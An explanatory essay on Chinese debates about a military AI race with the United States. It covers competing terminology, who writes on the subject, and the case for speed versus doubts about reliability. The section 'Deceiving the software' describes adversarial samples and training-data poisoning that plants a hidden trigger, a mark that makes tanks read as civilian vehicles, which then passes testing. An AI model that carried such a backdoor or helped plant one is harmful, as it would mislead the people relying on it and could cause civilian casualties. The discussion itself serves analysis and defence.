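# Chinese views on the risks of a military AI race and whether governance can restrain it

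## What is a military AI race, and who in China writes about it?

A military AI race is a competition in which states hurry to put artificial intelligence (AI) into their armed forces because each expects a rival to do the same. The competition between the United States and China is the best-known case. In China, military officers, defence engineers, university scholars and officials all write about it. In much of this work, they urge the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, to adopt AI faster, but also warn that a contest without limits could fill arsenals with systems that fail in combat or that commanders cannot stop. Which concern weighs more in Beijing directly affects whether international rules could restrain the race.

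Sometimes one author holds both views. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a review of 140 Chinese articles, quotes Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University, who wrote in 2016, "We can't be eager for quick success, but we can't sit still", and warned that a military that falls behind in AI may never catch up. In 2017 Wang Li, of the defence electronics company China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, wrote that China "urgently needs to catch up". But in 2022 Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned that reforms built on "a vague understanding of AI prospects" could set military modernization back. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019), written by the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association for foreign readers, likened the contest to the Cold War arms race and predicted an "algorithm race" between AI powers.

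### The terms

Several basic terms in this debate mean different things in Beijing and Washington. In 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began unofficial expert talks (a Track II dialogue) on AI in national security. The two teams decided they needed parallel glossaries to be sure of each other's meaning. Brookings (2024) published the American experts' definitions, which the team does not present as official. CISS published the Chinese experts' definitions as *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024).

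Military AI is AI that armed forces use for anything from logistics and intelligence analysis to targeting, command and weapons. It includes programs that predict when a truck engine will need repair and programs that pick out a tank for a missile to hit.

The PLA calls rebuilding its forces around AI "intelligentization" (智能化). It follows mechanization, which gave the army engines and armour, and informatization, which connected it through computers and networks. For example, an informatized force sends a radar's data to a missile battery, and intelligentization adds software that recommends which battery should fire. China's leader, Xi Jinping, urged the PLA to speed up intelligentization in 2017. In 2022, he called for faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces", according to Yuan (2026) in *China and AI-Military Integration*. The term remains vague. The PLA has released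 no official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war, and Bresnick (2024), in *China’s Military AI Roadblocks*, considers the vagueness deliberate.

In an arms race, each state adds weapons because the other does. For example, one navy buys a hundred armed drones, its rival buys two hundred, and the first navy orders more. The race becomes a race to the bottom when both sides cut testing and safeguards to field systems first. An air force might, for instance, skip a year of trials because its rival has just unveiled a similar aircraft.

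A military AI race can start even if neither side wants a war. It can start through a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind. If, to defend itself, one country trains software to find missile launchers, its neighbour sees its own launchers exposed and builds more of them. Yuan finds this reasoning in Chinese work on AI and nuclear weapons, where authors expect low trust and uncertainty about the other side's intentions to drive an arms race in military AI.

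Chinese scholars disagree about what strategic stability means. In Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, a Chinese technical expert describes two schools. Men Honghua of Tongji University and like-minded scholars use the term for stable overall relations between countries, with nuclear weapons as one factor among many. This view is widely influential among academics and foreign policy practitioners. Technical experts and some military scholars, including Lu Yin, use the term more narrowly for a condition in which states have little incentive to launch a nuclear attack or engage in an arms race.

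The narrower sense of strategic stability has two parts. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first, as when both have missile submarines that no surprise attack could destroy. Arms race stability means that neither side gains by enlarging its arsenal, as when a country is confident that enough of its missiles would survive an attack that it need not respond to a rival's new weapons. The American glossary has no counterpart to the second part. It defines strategic stability as a condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to start using military force of any kind. A Chinese delegate who complains that an American programme harms strategic stability may mean that it will push China to build more weapons, which an American using the glossary could miss.

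Robustness is a system's ability to keep working in unfamiliar conditions or under attack. A robust recognition program can still tell a tank from a bus in fog, or after the enemy has painted the tank to confuse it. Reliability is how consistently a system does what it was designed to do; a drone that flies the same route correctly on a hundred test flights is reliable on that route. The Chinese experts include part of robustness in their definition of reliability, which requires a system to achieve its goals "under various conditions", have some resistance to malicious attack and have a fallback for severe problems. The Americans adopt a Pentagon principle that calls for well-defined uses and for testing within those uses. A system could meet the Pentagon's wording but fall short of the Chinese definition if battlefield conditions differed from those in testing.

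Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm when a system works, fails or is misused. A gun that fires without fault at anything crossing a line is reliable, but it is unsafe if civilians can cross the line. Chinese uses one word, 安全, for both safety and security. It is translated as "safety" in the English title of China's AI Safety Governance Framework and as "security" in the English name of CISS, so a translated text may mean something slightly different from the original.

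Human control is the requirement that people, not software, decide on the use of force. For example, an officer checks the target on a screen and can call off the strike. The Tsinghua CISS group applies the requirement to a system's whole life, from research to use in battle, and says people must be able to supervise, intervene, suspend and terminate throughout. The group notes that scholars coined "meaningful human control", a common phrase in debates on autonomous weapons, and that it is not an official military term. It takes the phrase to mean that a person confirms the critical steps, such as verifying the target, before the strike. An officer who approves a target in two seconds might meet this definition. The Americans also require the person confirming to make an informed, conscious decision and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack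 is lawful.

The opposite term, "loss of control", is even less settled. Li Qiang, who directs the military law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, wrote in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) that Chinese literature had no established definition of it for AI. He proposed one that applies when a system departs from the goals people set for it, or when people can no longer oversee it and step in effectively.

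### The authors and their institutions

Three PLA institutions matter most on this subject. The Academy of Military Science is a research body that reports to the Central Military Commission, China's highest military decision-making body. The National Defence University educates senior officers, and its scholars write about command and strategy. The National University of Defense Technology trains engineers and also employs strategists such as Zhu Qichao, who directs its Institute for Defense Technology and Strategic Studies. Authors at these institutions are the most likely to know about exercises and equipment, but they also have the least freedom to publish what they know. They write mainly for other officers and their superiors.

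Engineers in the defence industry, such as Wang Li, know the components they build and the faults found in the laboratory. They have less reason to know how commanders plan to use the finished system. They write for other engineers and the military customers who pay for the work.

Civilian scholars know more about foreign debates and diplomacy than about Chinese weapons. Their main institutions include CISS at Tsinghua, Peking University, Fudan University and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. They publish in Chinese for colleagues and policymakers, and many also write in English. Qi Haotian of Peking University published *‘Smart’ warfare and China–U.S. stability* (Qi, 2022) in an English-language journal that his university produces. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan has co-written a Chinese-language article on how American military AI affects stability between the two countries, and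 explains Chinese concerns to foreigners in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (Jiang, 2026). The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association also writes for foreign readers, and produced its 2019 paper for the Stanley Center, an American foundation.

Officials present the government's authorised position in white papers, position papers and statements at the United Nations. Foreign governments are a large part of their audience. According to Jiang, the arms control white paper of November 2025 was the first to include a chapter on security governance in outer space, cyberspace and AI.

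The groups overlap, so a paper published under Tsinghua's name can draw on a good deal of military and diplomatic experience. Of the 14 people in the CISS glossary group, two work at the National University of Defense Technology and two are retired senior colonels from the National Defence University. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has written on AI and international relations for the same centre.

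People in the military and the defence industry also write much of the specialist literature. Bresnick focused on 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of them, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at non-PLA universities 12. Most of the other 11 gave no affiliation. More than three-quarters of the 59 appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other government bodies.

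### What a journal article is evidence of

An article in one of these journals presents a view that a specialist thought worth arguing and an editor was willing to print. It is not doctrine, the authoritative guidance on how the PLA will fight. A journal article may have one author and no official review, whereas *The Science of Military Strategy*, a book from the Academy of Military Science, had 35 authors, who coordinated the text with the relevant PLA departments, according to an essay in War on the Rocks.

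The PLA wants theory to feed into doctrine and has tightened its control over the process. New Regulations on Military Theory Work took effect on 1 March 2026. The PLA has not published the full text, but Tang (2026), in *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare*, pieced together its substance from official statements and the military press. Party committees hold overall responsibility. Managers assign research tasks by competition or directly to a chosen unit, and panels that include potential users judge the results. New theory must still be incorporated into operational concepts and doctrine, and troops then need months of training. If the system works as planned, more PLA researchers will write on questions assigned by their superiors. Their articles would then reveal more about the institution's interests and less about their private views.

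Secrecy limits what these authors can report. Civilian scholars have little access to sensitive programmes, and Bresnick cautions that even PLA authors may not know of the latest systems or may lack permission to discuss them. An article that calls a Chinese capability weak is therefore evidence of what its author believes, which may be out of date.

Authors may censor themselves for political reasons, and the state can remove whole publications, so the surviving articles may be milder than the private debate. Open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, so Bresnick treats recommendations as evidence of shortcomings. If an author urges China to improve its testing, for example, Bresnick infers that the author thinks the testing is poor. This inference is sensible but can go too far, because some recommendations are routine, and an engineer who hopes for a bigger research budget has a motive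 to describe shortcomings.

The experts Bresnick studied wrote in Chinese for other Chinese defence experts, whom they had little reason to mislead. That makes it less likely that their admissions of weakness are a trick, as foreign readers sometimes suspect. Dennis Blasko, a retired US Army officer who has studied years of PLA self-criticism, reached a similar view in *PLA Weaknesses and Xi’s Concerns about PLA Capabilities* (2019), where he described it as "the PLA talking to itself". Such criticism seldom appears in English, and he found none of the PLA's standard general self-assessments in the defence white papers, which are written for foreigners. Still, not every admission is necessarily sincere. Blasko also describes the "problem show", a habit the military press identified in 2015, in which units reported problems merely to impress their superiors.

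Texts in English need the opposite caution, because their authors may believe every word and still be selecting what they want foreigners to hear. Blasko and Gunnell, in *Assessing the PLA’s Strengths and Weaknesses for Achieving the PRC’s Goals*, advise comparing the PLA's self-assessments with what it does and refrains from doing.

It is harder to establish whether a writer has influence than whether the writer is sincere. In an essay excerpted in Erickson's *Observations on PLA Studies*, Peter Mattis tells readers to look closely at who wrote a text and where that person works before treating it as authoritative. Wuthnow, Ji and Gilroy (2021) go further in *A Methodology for Evaluating Chinese Academic Publications*, proposing that analysts prioritize scholars whose influence on policy they can observe. Bresnick does not claim that the 59 articles he reviewed influenced anyone in the PLA.

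Foreign researchers also depend on China for access to its scholarship. Both Bresnick and the review of 140 articles drew on the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a database estimated to hold at least 90 per cent of the scholarly work published in China. Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023) reports that CNKI cut foreign universities off from some of its collections on 1 April 2023, apparently on orders from the security services. Bresnick had collected his articles two days earlier. The University of California began to regain access to the suspended databases only in mid-March 2024, according to the California Digital Library's notice *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024).

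Another set of rules, in force since 1 March 2025, governs military information on the internet. Analysts in Asia Society's *PLA Watch #1* (2025) expected the rules to curb the images, maps and reports of troop movements that bloggers share. Outsiders would use such material to check whether a weakness described in a journal still exists in the field.

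## Why do many Chinese authors want China to move faster?

Many Chinese authors want the PLA to adopt AI faster because they think the United States is ahead and may pull further away. The fullest evidence comes from Jinghan Zeng's review of 140 Chinese articles, *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (*International Affairs*, March 2025).

Zeng found 140 articles on CNKI, dating from 1988 to 2022, with both "intelligent" (智能) and "military" (军事) in the title. Ninety of them mention the United States, and the authors name it more often than all other countries combined. They measure China's progress against American progress and study American plans for ideas to copy. In 2021 one group of authors described China's pace in military AI as "relatively lagging behind". In 2017 Cai and Wei placed China behind the United States, Israel and Russia in practical applications.

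The sample leans towards enthusiasts because, as Zeng notes, people who write about military AI tend to believe in it. It also misses articles that have "war" or "weapons" in the title instead of the two search words. The counts are therefore a reliable guide to what specialists in this field discuss, but not to how the PLA as a whole rates the United States.

### From the Third Offset to China's 2017 plan

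In the oldest article in the sample, published in 1988, Qian Xiaojiang described the rapid development of American software for supporting military decisions and advised China to "have some sense of urgency". Few authors wrote about the subject until 2015. Zeng links the surge that followed to a handful of events, most of them American.

In late 2014 the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to preserve American military superiority through new technology. Many Chinese strategists concluded that AI was central to the plan and that China and Russia were its targets. Wang Li, the defence-industry engineer, thought the Americans meant to widen their lead over potential opponents, and wrote that "being backward means being under the control of others."

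The next shock came in early 2016, when AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the South Korean champion Lee Se-dol at the board game Go. DeepMind had built it for civilian purposes, but Chinese officers saw a use for the same methods in military command. Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defence University and two colleagues wrote the most cited and most downloaded of the 140 articles. Their article explains how AlphaGo works and concludes that its success could revolutionize military decision-making.

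Later that year the White House published a report on the future of AI and a national plan for AI research. Many Chinese strategists took the two documents as a sign that Washington was making AI a national strategy. In July 2017 China's State Council issued its own strategy, the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aims to make the country an AI superpower by 2030. It calls for AI to support military command, wargaming and defence equipment, and lists integrating military and civilian AI work as one of six key tasks. Zeng regards the plan as a swift imitation of the American approach, and other foreign analysts have also noted similarities between the two countries' plans, in both broad goals and policy details.

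The timing fits this account but does not prove it. Some Chinese AI initiatives began before 2016, as Zeng acknowledges. After July 2017, authors also had a domestic reason to write about military AI, because the government had told them it mattered and researchers could expect funding to study it. American events probably explain the start of the surge better than they explain its later growth.

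### Can a late starter catch up?

Fear of an American lead justifies haste only if China might be unable to close the gap later. Hu Xiaofeng warned in 2016 that it might be, based on a comparison of the three stages of military modernization. An army that is behind in mechanization can catch up by replacing its equipment. An army that is behind in informatization can still catch up, but only gradually, because informatization requires accumulated time and large scale. Hu wrote that intelligentization is essentially different, and that "war may not give you time to catch up".

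Ten years later, an article in the PLA's official newspaper, PLA Daily, described a way this could happen. In *把握作战体系智能化演进特征*, on how combat systems become intelligentized, Sheng, Liang and Song (2026) argue that such systems keep improving while they fight, because each battle yields data that improve the software. The side that learns faster therefore pulls further ahead the longer the war lasts. They also believe that no advantage established before the war will last, which weakens Hu's conclusion, because a side that starts behind could overtake the leader by learning faster.

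Li Hao and Du Yanbo objected to the rush in a 2022 article in the magazine *Military Digest*. They thought their colleagues overestimated AI, and they warned that bringing it into the PLA could cause "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" and prove counterproductive. An army that disbanded its reconnaissance units because it expected software to soon do their work, for example, would lose the old capability without gaining the new one if the software failed. Unlike Hu, who worried about the danger of waiting, Li and Du worried that the PLA would reorganize around a mistaken forecast. Zeng found similar caution in few of the other articles, which overwhelmingly called for urgent action.

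A calmer view also appears outside Zeng's sample, in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (Jia and Wang 2020), whose title uses "war" rather than "military", the word Zeng searched for. Jia Zifang of China Foreign Affairs University and Wang Dong of Peking University describe current AI as a tool that processes data according to explicit rules. They say it makes individual units more capable and unmanned ones cheaper, lets forces fight as a network without a single centre, and speeds up the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. They expect a more effective form of informatized war, still fought by connected units, and think the change will help preserve the fragile balance between the great powers.

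If Jia and Wang are right, a country that is behind in AI can catch up slowly but without disaster, much as Hu said it could in informatization. The case for hurrying therefore depends heavily on Hu's claim that intelligentization is different in kind from informatization. He based that claim on a board game and American research programmes in the year of AlphaGo, when there was little experience of AI in combat.

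### The argument since 2022

Zeng's sample ends in the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a later article, *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025), he argues that the chatbot's success made the Chinese anxious again about falling behind the United States. Unlike AlphaGo, it also raised the fear that a foreign machine might spread ideas that threatened the Communist Party's rule. These fears led Beijing to regulate generative AI at home, but they also led to calls for more of the technology.

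Military interest has continued to grow. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, counted 967 AI-related articles in PLA Daily in 2018 and 2,513 in 2025. The newspaper belongs to the Central Military Commission and prints nothing without authorization, so the increase shows what the Commission wants officers to read about, but not what they think. Lim searched for keywords, so an article on warehouse software may count the same as a demand for faster adoption. Over the same years, articles that reserve the final decision for a human commander rose from 45 to 153, so the newspaper has been reassuring commanders about AI while promoting it.

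In 2026 a PLA Daily commentary called the American and Israeli campaign against Iran a "turning point", Liu reports in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* (*South China Morning Post*). The commentator believed that armed forces had for the first time used AI through the whole cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence to choosing targets, planning strikes and assessing the damage. He or she concluded that the PLA should integrate AI faster. The argument resembles the one drawn from AlphaGo in 2016, but a military campaign is stronger evidence about war than a game of Go.

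China's leader, Xi Jinping, also wants the country to move faster. On 30 July 2026 he told a Politburo study session that the PLA should make more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and "gradually build an intelligent military system", according to *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026), which cites the state news agency Xinhua. The word "gradually" leaves officers some room for caution, and Xi also called for rigorous testing under combat conditions.

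The ambition has grown too. Zeng found that authors writing up to 2022 wanted to catch up with the United States rather than overtake it. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) for the American research organisation RAND, reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025 in PLA-linked publications. It describes a military that wants to match or exceed American capabilities by mid-century. Fu Wanjuan of the National University of Defense Technology, whom the study cites, wrote in 2025 that the PLA's strategy aims at "a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries", with China ahead. In 2017 Wang Li had warned of a generation gap that would leave China behind if it missed its chance.

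Chinese writers call this hope "overtaking on the curve" (弯道超车). The phrase compares a change of technology to a bend in a race, where a driver may pass a rival he could not pass on the straight. The leader's older strengths count for less when the technology changes. Yuan finds the phrase in current discussion of military AI. Relying on foreign research, he judges that China has not yet overtaken the United States but is rapidly narrowing the gap.

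Two Taiwanese analysts, Chai and Hsieh (2024), were more doubtful. In *The Development and Challenges of China’s Military Intelligentization*, they thought American technology restrictions and other obstacles would keep China behind in the short term. They expected the PLA to compensate by concentrating on particular kinds of operation or by using existing equipment in new ways. China could then be dangerous in a war over Taiwan while trailing the United States in AI overall.

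Chinese authors have kept calling for speed even as outsiders report that the gap with the United States is shrinking. One reason may be that their aim has shifted from catching up towards taking the lead. Another may be habit, since for a decade a warning about American progress has been a standard way to open an article on military AI.

### How the fear confirms itself

Zeng infers from the 140 articles that fear could drive China and the United States into a contest neither needs. Chinese authors see an American programme and conclude that the gap is widening, so they ask the state to intervene and spend more. American commentators see China's spending and its national plan and conclude that China is winning, or has already won. Washington responds by funding its own forces and restricting sales of advanced chips to China, which Chinese authors then cite as proof that they were right to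 worry. Each country could think it was only reacting to the other, and Zeng warns that the resulting contest could lead to conflict between two nuclear powers.

His articles support the beginning of this chain better than the rest. They show that Chinese specialists are anxious about the United States and want more investment, but not that this anxiety changed the PLA's budget. Purchasing records come closer to showing that. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and found that it wanted AI for command, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. So the PLA is trying to buy what these specialists recommend, but a request for targeting software does not show whether the buyer feared the United States or simply wanted better targeting.

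The same three analysts also provide an example from the American side. *China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026), published in *Foreign Affairs*, describes China's rapid push to bring AI into its military and considers what this means for American security. The warning may be justified, but a Chinese strategist could still quote it to argue that Washington is about to speed up.

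Mistaken estimates can also drive this process. *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines 58 Chinese journal articles from 2016 to 2020. The Chinese authors tended to credit the American military with more AI than public reporting supported, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections. The study compares this with the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when Americans wrongly feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. Chinese experts frequently cited the gap with the United States as a reason to accelerate research. If American analysts also overestimate China, each country will be arming against a stronger opponent than it actually faces.

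Zeng concludes that the world increasingly needs a governance system to promote robustness, reliability and safety in military AI. This is his own conclusion, not a consensus among the 140 articles, most of which press China to adopt AI quickly. He reasons that because Chinese strategists follow American plans so closely, they might also adopt American safeguards if the United States sets a good example. But most of the imitation he documents involves ideas that were expected to increase military strength. Strategists who copy a plan for drone swarms because they fear losing to them don't have a similar motive to copy limits on swarms.

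### Is it an arms race?

"Arms race" may be the wrong name for military competition in AI. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile, and that military spending on it is too small to count as an arms race. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, under which two or more countries with roughly comparable strength and closely linked foreign policies increase their military spending abnormally fast because of the competition between them. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25.

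The United States and China arguably meet the conditions about strength and linked policies, but they don't meet the one about spending. Bloomberg Government estimated the Pentagon's AI research and development at $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 per cent of a budget of more than $700 billion. For AI alone to raise that budget by 10 per cent, AI spending would have had to rise to about $75 billion in a single year.

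The figure is old and covers only the American side, and Scharre calls all such estimates crude. The calculation also shows a weakness in the test. Software is cheap compared with ships and missiles, so two militaries could hand much of their targeting to AI without a visible increase in either budget. Wallace's definition suits the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War, when the two countries competed by building expensive ships that were easy to count. It would miss a race in which the main change is how fast each side lets its machines act.

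Scharre prefers to call the competition a security dilemma, and points out that it can leave both sides worse off even if it costs little. For example, Germany developed poison gas in the First World War partly because it feared French work on the same weapon. Gas increased the suffering of soldiers on both sides and gave neither a significant advantage.

Scharre's main worry about AI is speed. If one side's machines respond in seconds, the other side can't wait minutes for an officer to decide, so it automates too. Each step is sensible for the country taking it, but together they could produce a war too fast for people to direct. Some Chinese scholars have imagined the same outcome and call it a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions. The pressure to be first could also lead militaries to cut testing short. Both dangers can arise without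 an abnormal defence budget, so the worry in the 140 articles that describe a race is still valid even if "race" is the wrong word. Scharre still advises governments to stop using the word, because officials who believe they are in a race are more likely to take shortcuts.

Some Chinese authors warn of a military AI arms race while also describing pressure to keep up. In *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, Ding and Jiang (2025) argue that Washington's pursuit of military superiority could set off an AI arms race and, by unsettling nuclear deterrence, raise the risk of war. They want China to promote a global code of conduct, but also to strengthen its own capacity for intelligentized warfare. An American reader worried about the PLA could take that buildup as a reason to spend more. Writing in PLA Daily, Sheng and colleagues name no rival, but say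 that competition helps drive intelligentization, as every major country tries to avoid an obvious gap in capability. They also warn of an arms race and call for red lines on military AI.

Qi Haotian of Peking University thinks "security dilemma" is too mild a term for the race. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, agrees that each country invests more because it fears falling behind, so that both may "win the race but lose security". But in a pure security dilemma the two sides want only to keep what they have, and Qi thinks that China and the United States each also hope to use AI to shift the balance in their own favour. Fu's generational gap and the American Third Offset both fit that description. Reassurance can calm a country that arms out of fear, and better information about American programmes might correct some of the errors CSET found, but neither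 would do much to restrain a country that arms to get ahead.

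## Why do Chinese experts doubt that military AI is reliable enough?

Many Chinese specialists who want the PLA to adopt AI also think the systems available to it would fail too often in war. Bresnick's study is the fullest survey of their doubts. He read 130 Chinese journal articles on AI and future warfare and selected 59 because they discuss obstacles. People in the PLA and the defence industry wrote most of the 59.

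These authors generally favour developing military AI, and they expect it to speed up decisions, make strikes more precise and let drones fight in swarms. But they describe existing systems as unreliable, fragile and unstable. They fear that such systems could hit civilians or friendly troops, start or widen a war, or do little to help the PLA win one.

Some of the obstacles are common to all armed forces. Bresnick notes that the US military also struggles to make AI trustworthy, manage its data and protect its networks. Other obstacles seem more serious for China, which has little combat data, trails foreign makers of advanced sensors and has weak standards and testing for military AI.

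### Training for war on peacetime data

Software that recognises targets or recommends plans learns from examples, and China has few examples from combat because it has not fought a war in more than four decades. Several authors describe how this could make a system fail. Engineers train the software on records of exercises, which are smaller and less intense than real fighting. The software may learn, for instance, that vehicles move in tidy columns and that radio links stay open. When the columns scatter and the enemy jams the radios in battle, the software still applies these patterns and may miss a target or recommend a plan that suits only an exercise.

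A war would not fully solve the problem. Some authors point out that battle data are hard to label, because confusion and enemy deception leave people unsure what a sensor detected. The PLA also wastes data it already has. Two authors at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote in 2020 that the military keeps some data on paper and seldom digitizes them, so other units can't use them to train their systems.

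Poor sensors also make military AI less reliable. The vice chairman of a Chinese sensor industry alliance wrote that the country's sensors were much lower in quality than the best foreign ones. Other authors describe difficulty telling warships from civilian vessels in crowded waters. Better software can't correct this if the image is too poor.

The authors suggest several remedies. One is transfer learning, which adapts a model trained on one problem to a similar problem with fewer examples. Others are to generate data by simulation and to hire commercial firms that process data well. Simulation is limited because a simulated war contains only what its designers expect to happen. Some doubt that any amount of data can give a weapon the equivalent of combat experience.

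PLA Daily now discusses these problems often. Lim counted nine articles linking AI to the quality or management of data in 2018, 77 in 2025 and 71 in the first half of 2026. The newspaper has warned that a model might direct fire at secondary targets because its training data were skewed. It has also described a "high score, low ability" trap, in which a model trained on a narrow set of examples does well in tests but is of little use outside them.

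Lim thinks the newspaper leaves out one important cause of bad data. Of the six officers Xi Jinping appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022, only one remains. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear may report that their units are ready when they are not. Software that uses reports on readiness and supplies to help commanders decide would then learn from false figures. The problem would affect software that finds targets in sensor data much less. Lim found no PLA Daily article that connects the purges with the quality of AI data, although disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025 warn against "fabricated training results". He gives no example of false reports harming a Chinese AI system, so the danger is plausible but undocumented.

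### Deceiving the software

An enemy can also cause failures deliberately. In 2020 an author in the journal *National Defense Technology* warned about adversarial samples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. Suppose a program has learned to recognise tanks from thousands of photographs. It relies on whatever features separated tanks from other vehicles in those photographs, which may include patterns no person would notice. An enemy who discovers such a pattern can cover it with paint or netting. The program then classifies the tank as a truck, while the system appears to the operator to be working normally.

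Other authors fear that an enemy could contaminate a system's training data. An intruder might add pictures of tanks that carry a small white mark and label them "civilian vehicle". A system trained on these pictures learns that the mark means "civilian", but it still passes its tests because none of the test pictures shows the mark. In a war, the enemy could then paint the mark on its tanks so that the system classifies them as civilian vehicles.

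One expert Bresnick cites argues that AI is harder to trust when a military can't tell whether an enemy has already entered its network. Others add that a larger store of data is harder to protect, which is a problem for a military that needs more data.

Jamming creates a similar difficulty because drones depend on radio links. Some experts want to make drones more autonomous so that they need these links less, but this would leave more decisions to the software that other experts distrust.

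The PLA fears deception, and because it also trains to fool other forces' sensors, it has good reason to doubt its own. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes an exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, in which one force seemed to have destroyed its opponent's artillery but had fallen into a trap.

### Testing and explaining

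Testing should reveal many of these faults, but these experts doubt that China's testing is good enough. Niu Yifeng and Wang Chang wrote in 2021 that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet. For example, if ten conditions matter, such as light, weather and jamming, and each can take ten values, there are ten billion combinations. Testers have to choose a few of them, and the enemy will look for the ones they left out. Niu and Wang add that tests can be dangerous, and other authors complain of the cost.

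China also lacks common standards for these tests. Without them, two manufacturers could both report that their software identifies 95 per cent of targets, even if one tested it on clear photographs and the other on photographs taken in fog. Authors therefore call for standard collections of test data and dedicated test sites. Several want everyone involved, from component makers to final users, to test their products separately before connecting them. A drone that flies well alone may still fail in a swarm, where it must constantly exchange data with the others.

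Even a well-tested system may be hard to trust if people can't understand why it produced a particular output. How well they can understand this is called the system's explainability. Neural networks, which underlie most modern AI, are hard to explain because each decision depends on a vast number of numerical settings. Suppose a program recommends that an officer strike a hill because it has detected a command post there. If the officer can't see whether the detection was based on radio traffic or the shape of a shadow, he has little basis for judging the recommendation.

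Some Chinese experts worry that soldiers may ignore an AI system they don't understand, so the PLA will have paid for something it doesn't use. They also worry that soldiers may follow the system without checking it, a habit known as automation bias. An officer can learn from tests how often the system has been right, but not whether it is wrong in the present case.

### Why two reviews found different amounts of caution

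Bresnick found misgivings throughout his 59 articles, whereas Zeng found caution rare in the 140 discussed above. Their findings differ mainly because they chose their articles differently. Zeng used two broad search words. Bresnick searched titles and abstracts for pairs of terms such as "weapon" and "artificial intelligence" or "strategic stability" and "machine learning", and someone who writes about AI and strategic stability is probably already worried about it.

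Bresnick read 130 articles and selected the 59 (45 per cent) that discuss obstacles. This share suggests that obstacles are a common subject in the literature he searched, but many of these authors may only want better sensors or more data.

The two reviews also looked for different things. If an engineer wrote that target-recognition software is fragile and that China must urgently fund research to improve it, Bresnick would record a doubt about the technology and Zeng would probably record a call for speed, and both would be right. Few of the writers Bresnick cites conclude that the PLA should slow down, though at least one explicitly calls for caution in applying military AI.

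### New doubts about language models

Bresnick's articles end in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, and some of their complaints are now out of date. Several authors described AI as suited only to narrow tasks and unable to reason about abstract ideas. Today's large language models, which can write plans and computer code, have largely overcome that limit, but they have also given Chinese researchers new reasons for doubt.

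One reason is hallucination, in which a model states invented facts as if they were true. In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) wrote that hallucination made the output of large language models too unreliable to use directly in military intelligence work on public sources. The team, which included two researchers from the Academy of Military Science, collected about 100,000 dialogue records and used them to adapt LLaMA-13B, a model from the American company Meta. Their version, ChatBIT, outscored the similar model Vicuna-13B on all four of their measures.

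Those measures count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer. A reply that gives a missile's range as 300 kilometres instead of 800 could share almost every word with the correct one. ChatBIT's scores therefore show that it had learned to write more like the reference answers, but it may still have been inventing facts.

Two years later, in June 2026, engineers at the institute that designed China's J-20 and J-36 fighters wrote that AI models still made up aircraft specifications and got radar parameters wrong, according to MiGFlug's *China’s J-36 Designers Warn Against AI Hallucinations in Combat*. A designer could waste years shaping a stealth aircraft to evade a radar that doesn't exist. The engineers still see some use for the models in intelligence work.

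Press accounts of Chinese technical papers can mislead, and MiGFlug, an aviation website, relied on one in the South China Morning Post. In January 2024 the same newspaper reported that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models, including one from the technology company Baidu. Baidu's shares fell 11.5 per cent in a day. The newsletter Pekingnology, in *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu*, argued that the underlying paper was vague and badly written and described no such experiment.

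Hallucination is now a subject of military research, and avoiding it has become a selling point. Li, Sun and fellow engineers at the National University of Defense Technology wrote *Survey of Hallucination Detection Methods for Large Language Models*. At a military technology fair in Beijing in June 2026, staff demonstrated a system that drafts text, diagrams and slides for defence researchers. Jiao (2026) reported in *更少“AI幻觉”的战场智多星* that, according to the staff, the system avoided hallucination by basing everything on real articles in a built-in library. This approach usually reduces invented facts, but a model can still misread an article, and the article itself may be wrong.

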